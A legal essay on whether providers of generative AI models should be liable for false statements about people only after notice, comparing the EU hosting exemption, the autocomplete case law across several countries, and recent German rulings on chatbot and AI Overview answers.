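# Notice-triggered duties of care for providers of generative models

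## Liability after notice, and why generated text does not fit it easily

Under a notice-triggered duty of care, a company that has been told about a kind of harmful content becomes responsible for it and must take reasonable steps to keep it from coming back. European law developed these rules for web hosts and other online services that carry what their users write. Courts and scholars now have to decide whether such rules suit the providers of generative models, meaning companies that offer the public, under their own name, a service that composes text or images on request.

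In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot about Anna Weiss, a baker, and it falsely answers that she has a conviction for fraud. A customer shows her the answer. She writes to the provider with a screenshot, explains why the statement is false and asks the company to stop the chatbot from repeating it. Nobody at the company wrote the statement, and probably nobody there had heard of her before the letter came. The question is what the provider owes her once it has received that letter.

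### The bargain for hosts

If a person had posted the same accusation on a web forum, the answer would be fairly settled. Article 14 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protects hosts, which are services that store information at their users' request. A host is not liable for what a user has stored as long as it does not know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access to it. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 carries over this rule, known as the hosting exemption, almost word for word.

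Knowledge here means actual knowledge of specific illegal content. Under recital 22 of the DSA, a host does not lose the exemption merely because it knows in general that some of its users post illegal content. The threshold is lower for damages claims, where the host also loses the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

Article 15 of the Directive, now Article 8 of the DSA, forbids states to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegality. Without that ban, the exemption would give hosts little protection, since a claimant could always argue that the host would have known if it had looked. The ban covers only general duties, so a duty to monitor in a specific case remains possible. Article 14(3) of the Directive, now Article 6(4) of the DSA, also leaves courts and authorities free to order a host to end or prevent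 an infringement, even if the host has done nothing wrong and owes no damages.

Liability after notice spares the host the impossible task of reading everything users post, and it gives the victim a quick remedy against a company she can find. But the host is not liable for harm done before it knew. This is tolerable on a forum partly because the user who posted the content can be held responsible, and recital 27 of the DSA refers to users' liability for the illegal content they provide. Anna Weiss has no such person to turn to, because the user who asked the chatbot about her typed an innocent question. If the provider is not liable for the period before her letter, very likely nobody is.

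Recital 17 of the DSA explains that the exemption rules establish only when a provider cannot be liable. Other Union or national law determines when it is. A host that ignores a notice therefore loses its protection, but the victim must still have a claim against it under that other law, usually national law.

Three kinds of duty can follow from such a claim, and people often confuse them. Takedown means removing the reported item, so the forum deletes the post about Weiss. Staydown means the forum must also prevent the post's return, which raises the question (a matter for later case law) of whether a reworded accusation counts as the same post. A duty of care is looser than either and requires the company to take whatever preventive steps are possible and can reasonably be expected of it. Recital 48 of the Directive expressly allowed member states to impose such duties on hosts to "detect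 and prevent certain types of illegal activities". That permission is in some tension with the ban on general monitoring.

### Making it stop, and making someone pay

Weiss may want an injunction ordering the provider to stop, and damages for, say, the wedding orders she lost. Under German law, only the damages claim requires fault. The injunction claim rests on section 1004 of the Civil Code, which courts apply by analogy to personality rights. Weiss must show that an unlawful interference threatens to recur and that the provider is legally responsible for it, but not that the provider acted intentionally or carelessly. For damages under section 823(1), she must prove intent or negligence.

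A claim that does not require fault can still have conditions. Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* explains that German courts treat a host as an "interferer" (Störer), against which a claimant can obtain an injunction only if the host has breached a duty to check. Feng writes that the Federal Court of Justice, by including this duty, in effect made the injunction depend on a breach of duties of care, and so limited what a host must do to measures that are technically feasible and economically reasonable. A claim against a host therefore usually begins with a complaint, even though it does not require fault.

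The distinction matters for Weiss because her letter affects the two claims differently. To recover damages for harm before the letter, she would have to show that the provider was negligent in running a service that could invent convictions at all, which is a broad argument and a hard one to make. For harm after it, she can point to a specific warning and ask what the company did. The past matters less for the injunction. If the chatbot is likely to repeat the accusation and the provider has a duty to prevent that, she can ask for an order whether or not she lost any customers.

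### What a generative service consists of

A chatbot is more accurately described as a service with several parts than as a large archive containing the false sentence. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of American copyright law, describes a supply chain that runs from human works through datasets and training to a deployed service, and stresses that companies make separate choices at each stage.

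A text generator is built around a trained model, a file containing a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts these numbers on huge quantities of text until the model predicts well which piece of text comes next. Models can reproduce some training passages verbatim, so the parameters do contain information about the training text. But that information has no identifiable location in the file, so an engineer cannot look up "Weiss, Anna" and read what is stored about her.

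To put a model to use, the provider places it inside a larger system and usually gives it standing instructions, which accompany every user's question and cover, for example, how to treat requests about private individuals. Many services also retrieve documents by searching the web or a database, and give them to the model along with the question. The accusation could arise this way if the search turns up a court report about a different Anna Weiss. Retrieval does not fully determine the answer, though, because a model may fail to use the added material, as Lee and colleagues note.

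The model builds an answer piece by piece. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the service typically picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two users who ask the same question can get different answers. The provider can also add one filter that checks the question before it reaches the model and another that checks the answer before the user sees it.

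One company may control all these parts, or several may share them, but Weiss can see only the name on the screen. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the model's creator, who trains it, from the deployer, who runs it and gives others access, and from the user.

### No item to delete

Notice procedures for hosts assume that the material has a location. Article 16 of the DSA requires hosts to make it easy for people to submit notices that give the material's exact electronic location, such as its URL. Under Article 9, official orders against illegal content should contain similar information. Under American copyright law, a notice should likewise give enough detail for the host to find the material, and Lee and colleagues call a valid notice of that kind "a roadmap". The host finds the item, compares it with the complaint and deletes it. Anyone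 can check the result by opening the link.

Weiss can supply a screenshot, but it shows one output from one user's conversation. The provider may well keep a copy of that conversation and could delete it, but the next person who asks about her might still read that she is a fraudster. If the accusation came from a web page, the provider could stop its search tool from retrieving that page. This would be a real remedy, but only where a page is the cause, and it would leave the page online.

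An accusation that comes from the model itself is harder to remove. "There is no simple analogue for takedown in generative-AI models," Lee and colleagues write. In 2024, removing one training example's influence from a model's parameters was an unsolved research problem. Retraining the model from scratch was the safest course, but they judged it completely unworkable to do so after each new notice. (A later section covers methods for editing models.) They were writing about copyright, where there is at least an identifiable original work. Weiss may be worse off, because possibly no document in the training data accuses her of anything, and the model put the conviction together from her name, her trade and the general pattern of local crime reports. If so, there is no accusing document to remove, even with a perfect technique for removing documents.

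What she is really asking for concerns the future. A little notation makes this precise. Let x be a question and y a complete answer, and let P(y | x) be the probability that the service gives answer y to question x. Let C be the set of all answers that tell the reader, in whatever words, that this Anna Weiss has a fraud conviction. C is an output class: a set of outputs that share the feature that makes them harmful. The chance that a user who asks x receives the accusation is then

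P(C | x) = the sum of P(y | x) over every answer y in C.

A forum can remove the one thing complained of by deleting a post, but the provider of a generative model has to lower P(C | x), the probability that the model makes the accusation C when asked question x. It has to do this for every question that might plausibly bring up the accusation, including questions that nobody has asked yet.

Suppose the accusation appears in 2 per cent of answers about Weiss. If 500 people ask about her, about ten of them will read it. But if Weiss tries the chatbot five times herself, she has roughly a 90 per cent chance (0.98 to the fifth power) of seeing nothing wrong, so a clean result would not show that the provider had fixed anything. Nor could she conclude from one recurrence after her letter that the provider had done nothing, because it might have cut the rate from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent.

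The same claim can also be worded in many ways. One answer may mention a conviction, another "the baker found guilty of cheating her suppliers", and a third may say it in German. A filter that looks for the sentence in the screenshot will miss all but the first kind, and perhaps most of those. Blocking every answer that contains her name will catch them all, but it will also block answers about her opening hours and about other people named Anna Weiss. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem with Elsa from *Frozen*. To stop a model from drawing her, a provider might have to steer it away from blonde cartoon characters in blue dresses, which would also exclude Alice in Wonderland and Cinderella.

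### Borrowing a rule written for someone else

The wording of the hosting exemption does not fit generated text either. Article 3 of the DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. Feng concludes that Article 6 does not apply directly to generated outputs, because users neither provide them nor ask the service to store them. That seems right for the sentence about Weiss, but less obviously right for text that a user types in or uploads, which the service may be storing on the user's behalf.

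The designation of ChatGPT as a very large online search engine does not settle who is liable for a false answer. The European Commission announced it on 31 August 2026 in a press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The DSA treats search engines as intermediary services, but the additional obligations, which ChatGPT must meet by January 2027, concern the assessment and reduction of systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The chat function does not necessarily search the web, and its own status remains open. Under recital 28 of the DSA, even an ordinary search engine is exempt from liability only so far as it qualifies as a conduit, a cache or a host.

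If a chatbot's answers fall outside the exemption, the ban on general monitoring does not protect the provider either, because Article 2 of the DSA limits the regulation to intermediary services. The provider would not be automatically liable, since the exemption does not create liability. Its liability would depend on ordinary national law, and any rule that made its duty begin with a notice would need a new justification.

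Feng proposes that German law should hold providers of generative systems liable for neglected duties of care. In principle, providers would learn of infringements through notices from right-holders or trusted third parties, with proactive monitoring where the risk of infringement is higher. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues had instead suggested a safe harbour for deployers that use strong technical safeguards, so that protection depends on precautions as well as on the response to complaints. Lee and colleagues treat notice and removal as one of several regimes that American courts might choose. If courts chose it, they argue, the provider's duties would drift towards those of a web host, because two decades of precedent have shaped expectations of how a responsible online company behaves. They may well be right about the form such a rule would take, but precedent is a weaker reason to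 adopt one, because the earlier cases concern services that host material they can delete.

Whoever writes such a rule for Anna Weiss must decide whose statement the accusation is, because a company has a weak case for waiting for a complaint about its own statement. If the provider's duty does depend on her letter, the rule must specify what the letter has to contain when she cannot give a URL, and whether it covers only the sentence in her screenshot or the accusation in any wording and any language. The rule must also specify how much effort the provider must make to keep the accusation from recurring, since no available measure is certain to prevent it and the blunt ones suppress true information about her and other people. Where different companies trained the model, run the chatbot and supply the search results, the rule must specify which of them has to act on her letter.

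## The autocomplete rulings: a duty that begins with a complaint

Courts dealt with accusations generated by software well before today's AI chatbots. In April 2009 Google's search engine gained autocomplete, which suggests searches as the user types. A program chooses the suggestions, partly by counting other users' searches. In May 2010 a German businessman, identified as R.S. in the published judgment, found that Google was completing his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud).

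R.S. chaired a company he had founded, which sold food supplements and cosmetics online. He and the company argued in court that he had no link to Scientology, had defrauded nobody and had never been under investigation, and that no search result connected him with either word. They won a preliminary injunction on 12 May 2010. Google's German contact received it on 27 May, and both suggestions then disappeared. Google refused to accept the order as final, so the case went to a full trial, in which the claimants also sought their legal costs and R.S. sought compensation. Two courts in Cologne rejected their claims.

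Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) overturned the second of these decisions on 14 May 2013, in case VI ZR 269/12. That judgment, *Google “Autocomplete”*, is the obvious German precedent for text that a company's own software puts together.

### Two words as a statement

The Cologne appeal court had thought that users would take a suggestion to mean only that other people had searched for this combination or that the words occurred somewhere in the linked pages. It reasoned that both were true, so R.S. had to accept them.

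The BGH reasoned that someone who types a name into a search engine assumes, or at least thinks it possible, that the suggested words have something to do with that name. Google designs the function to meet this expectation, because useful suggestions attract users, whom it offers as an audience to its business customers. Popular combinations are useful because they tend to reflect real connections. Users will therefore take "R.S. fraud" to mean that there is a factual connection between R.S. and fraud. The court added that the average reader may not have a precise criminal offence in mind, but will at least take the phrase to mean that R.S. cheated someone in a morally blameworthy way.

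This is a lot of meaning to draw from a name and a noun, and a user could also read the suggestion as a question that other people have been asking. A chatbot's answer is less ambiguous. If it tells a customer in a full sentence that Anna Weiss has a conviction for fraud, the accusation is explicit and can be identified without a theory of what users expect.

### Google's own content

The BGH also held that the suggestions were Google's "own" content and attributed the infringement directly to Google. Google's program had analysed users' behaviour and produced the suggestions, so the search engine, rather than any third party, had joined the name to the words. The hosting exemption did not help Google because Germany had put it into the Telemedia Act, which limited a provider's liability only for other people's information. A provider was liable for its own information under the general law.

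The BGH still had to balance the parties' interests, because an interference with personality rights is unlawful in Germany only if the victim's interests outweigh those of the other side. Google could rely on its freedom of expression and its freedom to do business, and the court accepted that users benefit from the function. The claimants' interests prevailed because the suggestions were false, and nobody has to tolerate untrue statements of fact. The lower courts had not established that the suggestions were false, but at this stage the BGH had to proceed on the claimants' account.

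If a newspaper had printed that R.S. was a fraudster, he would have had a strong case for an injunction even without first complaining to the editor.

### The omission argument

Google's position was better than the newspaper's because the BGH held that Google's wrongdoing lay mainly in an omission. Google could be blamed only for not taking sufficient precautions to stop its software from producing suggestions that infringed people's rights. The court did not fault it for developing and running the software, which is a business activity that the constitution protects. The search engine was not designed to spread falsehoods about anyone, and defamatory combinations could arise only if users behaved in a certain way.

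This matters because the law treats omissions more leniently than acts. Someone who fails to prevent a harm is liable only if they could have prevented it and could reasonably have been expected to. German law draws a related distinction between a direct interferer, who causes the infringement, and an indirect one, such as a host, who only contributes to it. The BGH ruled that Google was liable only if it had breached a duty to check, the same condition it had applied to the host of a blog in 2011. It did so even though it had traced the suggestions directly to Google, which might have made Google a direct interferer.

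The court held that a search engine operator normally has to check suggestions only after it learns of an infringement, because checking every suggestion in advance would make a fast search aid impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, to run. If the person affected points out an unlawful suggestion, the operator must "prevent such infringements in future". This requires more than deleting the suggestion once, but the court did not specify how similar a later suggestion must be for the duty to cover it.

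The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions. The BGH said that a preventive filter may be both necessary and feasible in certain areas, such as child sexual abuse material, but did not explain what sets these areas apart. A likely reason is that a filter can recognise a search for abuse material as objectionable from the words alone, whereas "fraud" beside a name is unlawful only if the person is not a fraudster, which the search engine cannot determine.

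Two of the four points supporting the omission argument apply equally to newspapers. A newspaper's business also enjoys constitutional protection, and newspapers do not generally aim to print falsehoods, yet nobody describes a false article as a failure to take precautions. The argument must therefore depend mostly on the other two points, that users supply the raw material and that nobody can check all the suggestions beforehand. The last point is weaker than it looks. The BGH was surely right that a filter could not prevent every conceivable infringement of personality rights, but it does not follow that Google needed no filter at all until someone complained. Google could, for example, have stopped suggesting "fraud" after the names of private individuals. This would have removed some useful suggestions, since some people really are fraudsters and users have good reason to look them up,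 but the court did not weigh a partial measure of this kind.

Cheung's *Defaming by Suggestion*, which compares the German case with one from Hong Kong, offers a more pragmatic defence. She argues that Google would have to give up autocomplete if it had the full responsibility of a content provider, but that treating it as a mere host would be unfair to the people it harms, because it plays an active part in producing the suggestions. She sees Google as a "processor" somewhere between the two, and liability after a substantiated complaint as the sensible rule for it. On this view, the omission argument reaches a workable result, which matters more than the labels it uses.

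### Two suggestions, two outcomes

The BGH left open whether Google had breached its duty and sent the case back to the Cologne appeal court, which ruled on 8 April 2014. That court had previously found no defamatory statement in the suggestions, but now stressed that the BGH's reading was binding, according to a summary in Rechtsanwalt Möbius' *Google Rechtsprechung*.

The court ruled differently on the two words. Raab (2014), in *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries*, reports that R.S. asked Google by e-mail on 4 May 2010 to remove "Scientology". Google replied on 13 May that the suggestions were generated automatically and that it could not meet individual requests to change them. The court held that this refusal breached the duty to check and created a risk of repetition, so it granted R.S. his injunction for "Scientology". Google had removed "Betrug" quickly, which satisfied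 its duty, so the claimants had no claim over that word. R.S. received no compensation for either word because the judges did not consider Google seriously at fault.

Being called a fraudster is arguably worse than being called a Scientologist, and Google's software had produced both suggestions in the same way. The outcomes differed only because Google responded differently to the complaints. A provider that acts promptly on the first complaint can thus avoid even an injunction, and the victim bears any earlier harm. Anna Weiss, for example, would bear the loss of the wedding orders she missed out on before sending her letter.

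A response to a complaint has to be thorough as well as prompt. In November 2014 the Cologne regional court issued a preliminary injunction in another case, over the suggestions "fraud" and "suspected fraud". LHR, the law firm that represented the claimant, says that Google had made changes after his complaints, but that the suggestions still appeared if a user typed the letter "b" after the first search word. The court gave no written reasons, so this account comes only from the claimant's side. If it is accurate, Google had some trouble suppressing even a two-word phrase.

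### Where notice mattered abroad

In *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions*, Karapapa and Borghi (2015) counted more than 25 autocomplete cases brought in more than ten jurisdictions by 2015, and found no solid trend in the results. One useful way to sort the rulings is by what difference a complaint made.

In France it made none, at least for the offence of public insult. Google had been suggesting "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" (escroc means crook) to users who typed the beginning of an insurance company's name. According to the law firm Lexing, the company sent several formal notices without success before suing. The Paris appeal court ordered Google to suppress the suggestion and awarded one euro in damages. It noted that Google already excluded pornographic, violent and hateful suggestions and that its staff could correct the others by hand.

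The Cour de cassation (2013), France's highest civil court, quashed that decision on 19 June 2013, five weeks after the German ruling. It held that the suggestion came from a process that was purely automatic in its operation and random in its results, so the operator could not have intended to make the statement or to give the words a meaning beyond their being placed side by side. This may be a fair description of the first time the phrase appeared, but it is harder to accept for the period after the formal notices, when people at Google could have known exactly what the software was displaying. The court did not discuss that period separately.

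French law was stricter in a copyright case the year before. Record producers had complained that autocomplete steered people who searched for music towards sites with unauthorised recordings. In judgment no. 11-20.358 of 12 July 2012, the Cour de cassation accepted that Google could help by suppressing such suggestions, even though this could not be expected to be totally effective. The court based its reasoning on what Google could do about the infringements, and the company's intentions did not prevent that conclusion.

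The Milan court of first instance held Google liable in 2011 for suggesting "crook" and "scam" beside a man's name, but found for Google in another case in March 2013. According to a blog post, *Is Google liable for Autocomplete results?* (2013), the court reasoned in the 2011 case that Google had helped to produce the defamatory content and was tantamount to a content provider. This resembles the BGH's finding that the suggestions were Google's own content, but apparently without the omission argument that limited Google's liability there.

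Common-law courts reached something closer to the German result by a different route. Albert Yeung, a well-known entertainment businessman, sued Google in Hong Kong because it suggested the names of triad gangs alongside his own. In August 2014 the High Court refused to dismiss the claim at an early stage. The judge repeated her reason in a later decision, *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (2014). She said that Google ranks and aggregates old searches and reconstitutes them as new suggestions, rather than simply passing them on, so Yeung had a "good arguable case" that Google was a publisher. She did not decide whether it was one, and she gave Google permission to appeal.

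Hong Kong law treats anyone who intentionally helps to convey a defamatory text as a publisher from the start, even if they do not know what it contains. Those with a subordinate role, such as newsvendors, can escape liability by proving that they neither knew of the defamatory content nor had reason to know. They lose that defence once they receive a complaint about the content. As Cheung points out, the judge left open whether Google's role was subordinate enough for it to use the defence.

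An Australian court was more definite. Janice Duffy had complained to Google that it completed her name as "janice duffy psychic stalker", and Google had not removed the phrase. The Supreme Court of South Australia held in October 2015 that Google was a publisher of such a phrase if it failed to remove it within a reasonable time after being notified. Skinner (2015), in *Case Law, Australia*, reports that the judge set this time at one month. Google had offered no evidence of how long it takes in practice to remove a suggestion.

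The judge also dealt with the argument that had succeeded in France. In a passage about search results, quoted in *Google liable for defamation through search and autocomplete features* (Sookman, 2015), he accepted that software had generated the words. But he said that if Google's staff knew of them and left them in place, their continued existence was "the direct result of human action or inaction". This seems to explain better than the French reasoning why a complaint should matter, because even if an automatic process produced the accusation, somebody has to decide after a complaint whether it stays.

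Michael Trkulja, a music promoter, had won a similar case in Victoria in 2012, over search results that connected him with serious crime in Melbourne. The jury found that Google had published the results but had a defence for the time before his complaint, as Cheung recounts. In a later case he brought, a lower court expected this defence to be available almost always before notification, according to a High Court of Australia case summary. This protects companies less than the German rule does, because a company in Australia must show that it could not have discovered the defamatory content with reasonable diligence. A claimant could therefore in principle succeed without ever having complained.

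### Why waiting for a complaint suited autocomplete

The BGH treated whose content something is and when that person becomes liable for it as separate questions, so a provider can be liable only after notice even for its own content. Google lost the hosting exemption because the autocomplete suggestions were its own content, but the court reached the same notice condition under the general law on interferers.

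This protection is less secure than a host's. It depends on what judges think a company can reasonably do, so the duty to check may begin earlier if better filters become available. The BGH's remark about child sexual abuse material already suggests this.

The result was also plausible because autocomplete suggestions are only a few words long, so a victim can report the exact phrase and the company can put it on a block list. Google had experience with such lists. Karapapa and Borghi describe how it stopped suggesting words such as "torrent" and "rapidshare" under pressure from the entertainment industry. Blocking a suggestion also has little effect on other users, who can still type "R.S. fraud" and see every result.

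The court had a reason to see Google as something less than an author, because the words come from users' searches. Suggestions also shape searches, which weakens this reason, though somebody must still have typed the words first. Karapapa and Borghi discuss a snowball effect that a Paris court had described, in which a scandalous suggestion makes people curious, they click on it, and their clicks make it more popular.

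A chatbot's accusation against Anna Weiss need not have such an origin, and a block list would do very little to stop it because its wording varies. The BGH's practical point also applies to chatbots, because no provider could have a person check every answer before it appears. It is now in dispute whether that justifies letting the provider wait for her letter, and a Munich court has refused to extend the autocomplete ruling to AI answers.

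## Whether an AI answer is the provider's own statement

Since 2024, German courts have been deciding whether a false answer composed by a company's software counts as the company's own statement, making the company liable as a newspaper would be. Most have held that it does, but they have been less clear about whether a complaint still affects liability.

A company can make a statement itself or adopt someone else's (Zu-eigen-Machen). SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, explains that courts generally treat a platform that has adopted other people's content as if it had published that content itself. Under the BGH's test, a company adopts content if a reasonable average user, looking at all the circumstances, would conclude that the company has visibly taken responsibility for it. Courts should be slow to find adoption. In the AI cases, they often rely on both grounds at once.

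### The first rulings

In the earliest case, decided in 2024, the regional court (Landgericht, LG) in Kiel ruled on an internet portal that offers information about German companies. The portal's software, which few people would call a chatbot, took this information from announcements that companies must publish by law, then processed and republished it automatically. In doing so, it produced a false statement. The court held the operator liable as a direct interferer because the operator deliberately used the software to answer users' searches. It added that the operator had adopted the content by bundling a company's announcements and linking some of the information in them. The operator was liable whether or not it knew the statement was false. Feng, who describes the case, considers this standard unreasonably high, and noted in July 2025 that the judgment was still subject to appeal.

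According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the regional court in Frankfurt accepted direct liability for AI answers in principle, on competition grounds (case 2-06 O 271/25, 10 September 2025).

Two weeks later, on 23 September, LG Hamburg (2025) issued a preliminary injunction over a post by Grok, a chatbot that replies to users publicly from its own account on the social network X. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* records that the defendant was xAI, which operates the account. The post, from August 2025, listed German organisations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. It included Campact, a politically active association, with "a high share from federal funds". Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was true, but submitted nothing.

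The court based the injunction on the Civil Code provisions that protect personality rights, including those of associations. It saw no reason for users to discount a statement because an AI had written it. If anything, it reasoned, they would believe it more, since Grok described its statements as fact-based. The court held that xAI had "at any rate" adopted the statement by presenting it on the account. It did not discuss whether Campact had complained to xAI first, and the published copy lists as unknown whether the order is final.

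This case was fairly easy because the post had a fixed address, appeared publicly under the chatbot's own name, and was still online when the court ruled. A chatbot's answer to one customer about Anna Weiss has none of these features, so the adoption argument does not automatically apply to it.

On 12 May 2026, the higher regional court (Oberlandesgericht, OLG) in Hamm ruled on whether a business was responsible for false statements its chatbot made about the business itself (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). Aesthetify runs a medical practice's website, where a chatbot books appointments and answers patients' questions. The chatbot told users that the two doctors behind the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which both sides agreed was false. A consumer association sought an injunction under section 5 of the Unfair Competition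 Act, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. The company argued that the chatbot's mistakes were not its own business conduct. The court granted the injunction and held that the company would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision and takes the two as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The Hamm judgment was not final in June 2026. The court gave leave to appeal to the BGH because the judgment depended on new legal questions about attribution.

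A complaint would have told the doctors in Hamm little, since they already knew which titles they held. The provider of a general chatbot, by contrast, knows nothing about Anna Weiss until she writes to it. The Hamm ruling is therefore good authority for holding a business to what its chatbot tells customers about the business, but weaker authority for holding a provider to what its chatbot says about strangers.

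### The overview about a publishing house

In LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, a regional court in Munich considered statements about third parties on 28 May 2026. A publishing house, whose online shop is called Verlagshaus24, and one of its companies sought a preliminary injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that its search engine generates and displays with links to web pages.

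In January 2026 someone searched for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and included advice on what to do. A second search six days later produced similar accusations, along with the claim that the publisher billed people for services such as directory entries based on telephone calls that had never taken place. The first source that Google cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publishers.

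The court held Google liable as a direct interferer, rejecting its argument that it had merely displayed other people's information, as a search engine does, and could be at most an indirect interferer. The overview evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings, rather than just listing links and extracts. Google had chosen to introduce the AI, and only Google could influence it and its algorithms. Above all, the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other businesses, so the court treated the connection as Google's own statement.

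Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* questions the first part of this reasoning. Search engines have always used automated processes to rank, organise and present information, and it remains open whether synthesising that information in natural language should automatically make the result the provider's own. That doubt is reasonable if the summary is accurate, but much weaker if the summary makes an accusation that nobody had made before.

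### Why the court did not follow the older rulings

Both sides cited two BGH rulings that let a search engine wait for a complaint. The first, from 2013, concerned autocomplete. In the second, from 2018, the BGH held that an operator has to act on search results only after a specific notice of an obvious violation, meaning one it can recognise at first glance. The operator usually has no contact with whoever wrote the pages, so it cannot establish the facts. A general duty to check would also threaten search engines, without which nobody could make sensible use of the internet.

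LG München I found that neither reason applied to overviews. Google could check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone. Overviews were also not essential, because ordinary links already make the mass of information manageable. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that direct liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but they neither explained this nor offered evidence for it.

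Comparing the answer with the linked pages would have worked well here, since the law firm's warning clearly concerned somebody else. It would not help if a linked page contained the falsehood, or if a chatbot answered from its model alone and so had no page to compare. Weiss's provider could perhaps look for accusations of crime that no source supports, but that is a different check, which the court had no reason to consider.

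Vetrugno thinks the ruling gets its force from the point about necessity: "Take away the indispensability, and the privilege falls with it." Necessity distinguishes overviews from ordinary search results but not from autocomplete. People can search without autocomplete, yet the BGH allowed Google to wait for a complaint before acting on its suggestions. The Munich court therefore needed a further distinction, that an overview formulates an answer rather than a question. That is true of the wording, but the BGH had already read the two-word suggestion about R.S. as a statement of fact. The difference seems to be one of degree. The better argument is that users supplied the words in the 2013 case, whereas nobody had supplied the link between the publishers and the other businesses in the Munich case.

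Google also argued that users can see the links and know that they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with some research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that readers can understand without opening the paper. It also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link. The provider of a chatbot with a prominent warning might have a slightly better argument, but the comparison with headlines suggests that a general warning would not be enough.

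Finally, the court reasoned that the publishers had no claim against the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to react only to obvious violations, a victim of a less obvious one would have no adequate remedy against anybody. Anna Weiss would face the same gap if the chatbot had made up her conviction. The court's argument is strong against limiting the duty to obvious cases but weaker against requiring notice, because if providers had to investigate every substantiated complaint, victims would be unprotected only until they complained.

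### The hosting exemption and Google's other defences

The court attributed the overview to Google and therefore refused Google the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the DSA, explaining in one sentence that Google was not acting merely as a host. It refused the notice-and-takedown privilege for search engines on the same ground. The hosting exemption might not have protected Google anyway, because it does not bar injunctions. The refusal of the exemption depends entirely on the attribution, so a higher court that regarded overviews as other people's content would have to reconsider it.

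Some of the accusations in the overview, such as "dubious business practices", were opinions, which German law protects more generously than statements of fact. The court accepted that Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression but gave it little weight, because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they expressed nobody's conviction. The court thus treated the overview as Google's own statement for the purpose of liability, but hardly treated the opinions in it as Google's own when considering its defence. These findings are compatible if a company is responsible for a statement because it controls the system that produced it. But then the analogy with a newspaper is incomplete, since a newspaper can defend its opinions as somebody's view.

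Google also failed to defend the factual claims that were likely to damage the publishers' reputation, which it had the burden of proving true. It pointed to complaints on review sites, but the court did not accept posts by unknown users as proof and found no sign that Google or its AI had checked them. The publishers failed to stop some statements, such as the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. That claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

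By the time of the ruling, Google was displaying different overviews, including one with an express warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google argued that this removed any risk of repetition. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements reappeared, and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. German courts commonly require such an undertaking from newspapers too, but it is more demanding for the provider of a generative model, which cannot fully predict its system's future output the way a newspaper can be sure of not reprinting a sentence.

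Anna Weiss might also have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The court did not apply the GDPR in the publishers' case because it protects only natural persons. The court also noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, so a court hearing Weiss's case would have to consider it first.

### What the Munich court left open about notice

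In paragraph 45 of the judgment, however, the court remarked that a duty to check a particular statement might arise only after someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful. It did not have to decide the point, because the publishers had undisputedly complained by e-mail and through Google's online form. The court found that even then Google had not compared the overview with its sources.

The court rejected the further condition that the violation must be obvious. The BGH had introduced that condition for search results, where an operator would have to investigate pages written by third parties. Google could compare its own overview with the sources without those third parties' help, so the court saw no reason to let it ignore complaints that required some checking.

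Paragraph 45 can be read as a fallback argument that Google would lose even if notice were required. The court had already classified Google as a direct interferer, which ordinarily makes a separate duty to check unnecessary. A narrower reading is that the court was not ready to hold a provider liable without a complaint.

The dates favour the first reading. The injunction covers statements from the overviews of 20 and 26 January, and the publishers' lawyers did not write to Google until 2 February. If liability had begun only with that letter, the court would probably have had to examine what Google displayed afterwards. The publishers submitted a similar overview from 10 February, but the court cited it as evidence that the search had produced the disputed overviews, not as a separate infringement. Still, a later court could cite paragraph 45 to require notice, without having to say that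 the Munich judges had reached the wrong result. Anyone who cites the judgment for liability without notice should mention that Google had received notice.

### A Berlin court sees only search results

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) took a very different view of the same kind of product in case 52 O 62/26. When users asked for "fragrance twins" of the claimant's brands, the defendant's AI overview and "AI mode" named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The published judgment omits the defendant's name, but the description of the service fits Google. The court refused the claimant, a member of a perfume group, a preliminary injunction under EU trademark law and the law on unfair competition.

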